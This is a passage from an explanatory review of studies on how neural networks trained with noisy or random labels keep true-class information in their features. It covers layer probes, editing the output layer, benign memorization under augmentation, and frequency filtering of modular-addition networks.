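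To see when the gap opens, Ketha and Ramaswamy applied the probes at regular intervals during training. In most networks, the accuracy of the given probe rose together with the network's own test accuracy until the early peak. Both then fell, but the probe's accuracy on the best layers fell less and leveled off higher. They suggest that the same mechanism may drive both accuracies at first. The later gap arises mostly because the network loses accuracy that its features retain, and very little of it comes from the features gaining accuracy.

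The kind of probe matters after the peak. The minimum angle classifier uses squares of the features, so it could find class information that the network's output layer cannot use, since that layer only takes weighted sums. A linear probe was built to check this. It has one direction per class, the main direction of the features that share a given label, and predicts the class whose direction has the largest product with the image's features. In many layers this simpler probe did better than the quadratic one, especially at high noise rates, but in the early layers of ResNet-18 it did much worse.

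They also trained an ordinary linear classifier on the features, minimizing cross-entropy on the noisy labels for 20 epochs. In most of the networks, its accuracy fell after the peak in at least one or two layers, as the network's did. The two linear probes therefore differ in how much of the true class they appear to recover, even though they use the same features and labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that the trained classifier loses accuracy because it fits the wrong labels, as the network does. If so, much of what a probe recovers depends on how little it fits those labels.

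### Moving the probe into the output layer

A linear probe on the last hidden layer has the same form as the network's output layer, which multiplies the features by one list of weights per class. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore replaced those weights with the probe's class directions and set the layer's remaining constants to zero. The edited network makes the same predictions as the probe, and the edit requires no correct labels or further training.

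In most cases the edit immediately raised test accuracy at every epoch in the later part of training. Accuracy on the noisy training set, where it was also plotted, settled near the share of labels that are correct. At 40% noise that share is 64%, which is the accuracy a network would get by assigning every training image its true class. Together with the rise in test accuracy, this suggests that the edit undid most of the memorization, and that the last hidden layer had still grouped mislabeled images largely by true class.

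ResNet-18 was the exception. At lower noise rates the edit made it worse, because no probe found more information about the true class in its later layers than its output already contained. The residual network of Maini and colleagues likewise still predicted most of its wrong labels after they retrained its last layer. In residual networks, the wrong labels may have changed the late features, leaving little information about the true class for a new output layer to use.

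The edit shows that a network could use these features, since its own output layer can read them. It is weaker evidence about what the original output layer did with them. The improvement also tends not to last. Ketha and Ramaswamy edited networks at epoch 40 and continued training on the noisy labels for 60 epochs, with one run per setting:

- The convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST kept most of the gain at low and moderate noise.
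- The convolutional network on CIFAR-10 soon returned to the course it would have followed without the edit.
- The fully connected network on CIFAR-10 ended up worse than an unedited one at 80% noise.

Wherever training continued to reward fitting the wrong labels, the network usually went back to fitting them.

### Class features from random labels

All of these networks except the untrained ones were trained with some correct labels. Anagnostidis and colleagues removed that source of information by making every label random. In their network, an encoder, usually ResNet-18 without its output layer, produces the features, and a small fully connected network called the projector turns them into class scores. After training, they classified each test image by the correct labels of the 20 training images with the most similar encoder features. The table shows the accuracy of this probe with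 ResNet-18, in percent.

| Dataset | Untrained | Random labels | Random labels, augmentation | Correct labels | Correct labels, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.6 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 83.6 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.6 | 5.0 | 42.7 | 50.5 | 68.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.6 | 2.4 | 33.4 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Without augmentation, training on random labels erased most of the class information that the probe could find in the late layers of an untrained encoder. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy fell from 36.2 to 14.9% after the last of the encoder's four stages, but only from 36.9 to 34.3% after the first. This is the clearest evidence that memorization can destroy class information, but it comes from training without correct labels to counteract the loss.

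Adding random crops, color changes and mixup reversed the outcome. The network still fitted the random label of every original image, but its encoder features became far better than those of an untrained network. Anagnostidis and colleagues call this benign memorization. When they ran the probe with the random labels instead of the correct ones, its accuracy stayed at chance throughout the encoder. The probe fitted the random labels only in the projector, where its accuracy on the correct labels fell to chance.

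Augmentation doesn't work here by indicating which images belong to the same class. Anagnostidis and colleagues tested that idea by taking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and replacing the altered copies of each with 50 different photographs of the same true class, all given the same label. With correct labels this is ideal augmentation, and the probe reached 82.7%. With random labels it reached only 12.4%, because one group of 50 cats might be labeled "truck" and another "frog". Ordinary altered copies of the same 1,000 images gave 54.7%.

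The altered copies help because they look alike, so the network can learn similar features for all versions of an image. The average distance between the features of two versions of an image, divided by the average distance between those of different images, was 0.87 in an untrained network, 0.99 after training on random labels without augmentation, and 0.68 after training on them with augmentation. Features that change little with cropping and color also tend to place images of the same kind close together, though researchers are still studying why.

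The network here could not have gone through an early phase of predicting the true class, because its labels contained no information about the classes. Features that reveal the true class in the other probing results are therefore not necessarily left over from such a phase. They can also come from the images alone, particularly when training uses strong augmentation.

### Filtering the weights of a network that adds

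In modular addition, the form of the solution is known, which allows a more direct test than a probe. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* used the one-hidden-layer networks that fit wrong answers slightly before correct ones. At 80% noise, about 1,280 of the roughly 6,400 training questions have the right answer.

The filter treats a neuron's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer as three waves:

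1. Split the neuron's 113 answer weights into waves of different frequencies, and find the strongest.
2. Keep only that frequency in the answer weights, and the same frequency in the two lists of input weights.
3. Rebuild the network from what is left, without training it.

After training at 80% noise, this filter recovered the correct answers to nearly all new questions, while the frequencies it discarded mostly reproduced the wrong answers.

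Since the filter assumes the form of the solution, one may ask whether it finds a rule in the weights or puts one there. The positions of the waves help to answer this. Let $\varphi_a$, $\varphi_b$ and $\varphi_c$ be the starting points (phases) of a neuron's three waves and $f$ their frequency. For a neuron that squares its input, the useful part of its contribution to answer $c$ is proportional to

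$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f}{113}(a+b-c) + \varphi_a + \varphi_b - \varphi_c\right).$$

If $\varphi_a + \varphi_b = \varphi_c$, this is largest at the correct answer for every neuron, so the contributions add up. If the phases were random, the contributions would mostly cancel. The filter does not change the phases, and in the trained networks they nearly satisfied this equation, though less closely at higher noise rates. In an untrained network the phases would be random, so the alignment must come from training.

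In a further check, the researchers kept the trained weights fixed but replaced each neuron's activation function, ReLU (which outputs zero for negative inputs), with squaring or a mirror image of ReLU. Accuracy on new questions stayed the same or improved, while the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers. The rule therefore survives a change that disrupts the memorized answers.

The result extends beyond networks with one hidden layer, but it was weaker in a transformer. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the transformer's last layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and reduced the share of wrong answers the model fitted from 100% to 36.8%. Accuracy on clean training questions fell only to 98.1%.

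The filter does not divide the network exactly into rule and memory, because the outputs of the filtered network and the discarded frequencies don't add up to the original output.

Filtering shows that the weights contain the rule, but it is harder to establish whether the network applies that rule to a question it answers wrongly. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on four-digit addition, in which Du and colleagues removed many memorized answers by restoring late neurons to their outputs from before memorization. This result is consistent with a network whose earlier layers still compute what a correct answer needs and whose late neurons change the result for particular sums.
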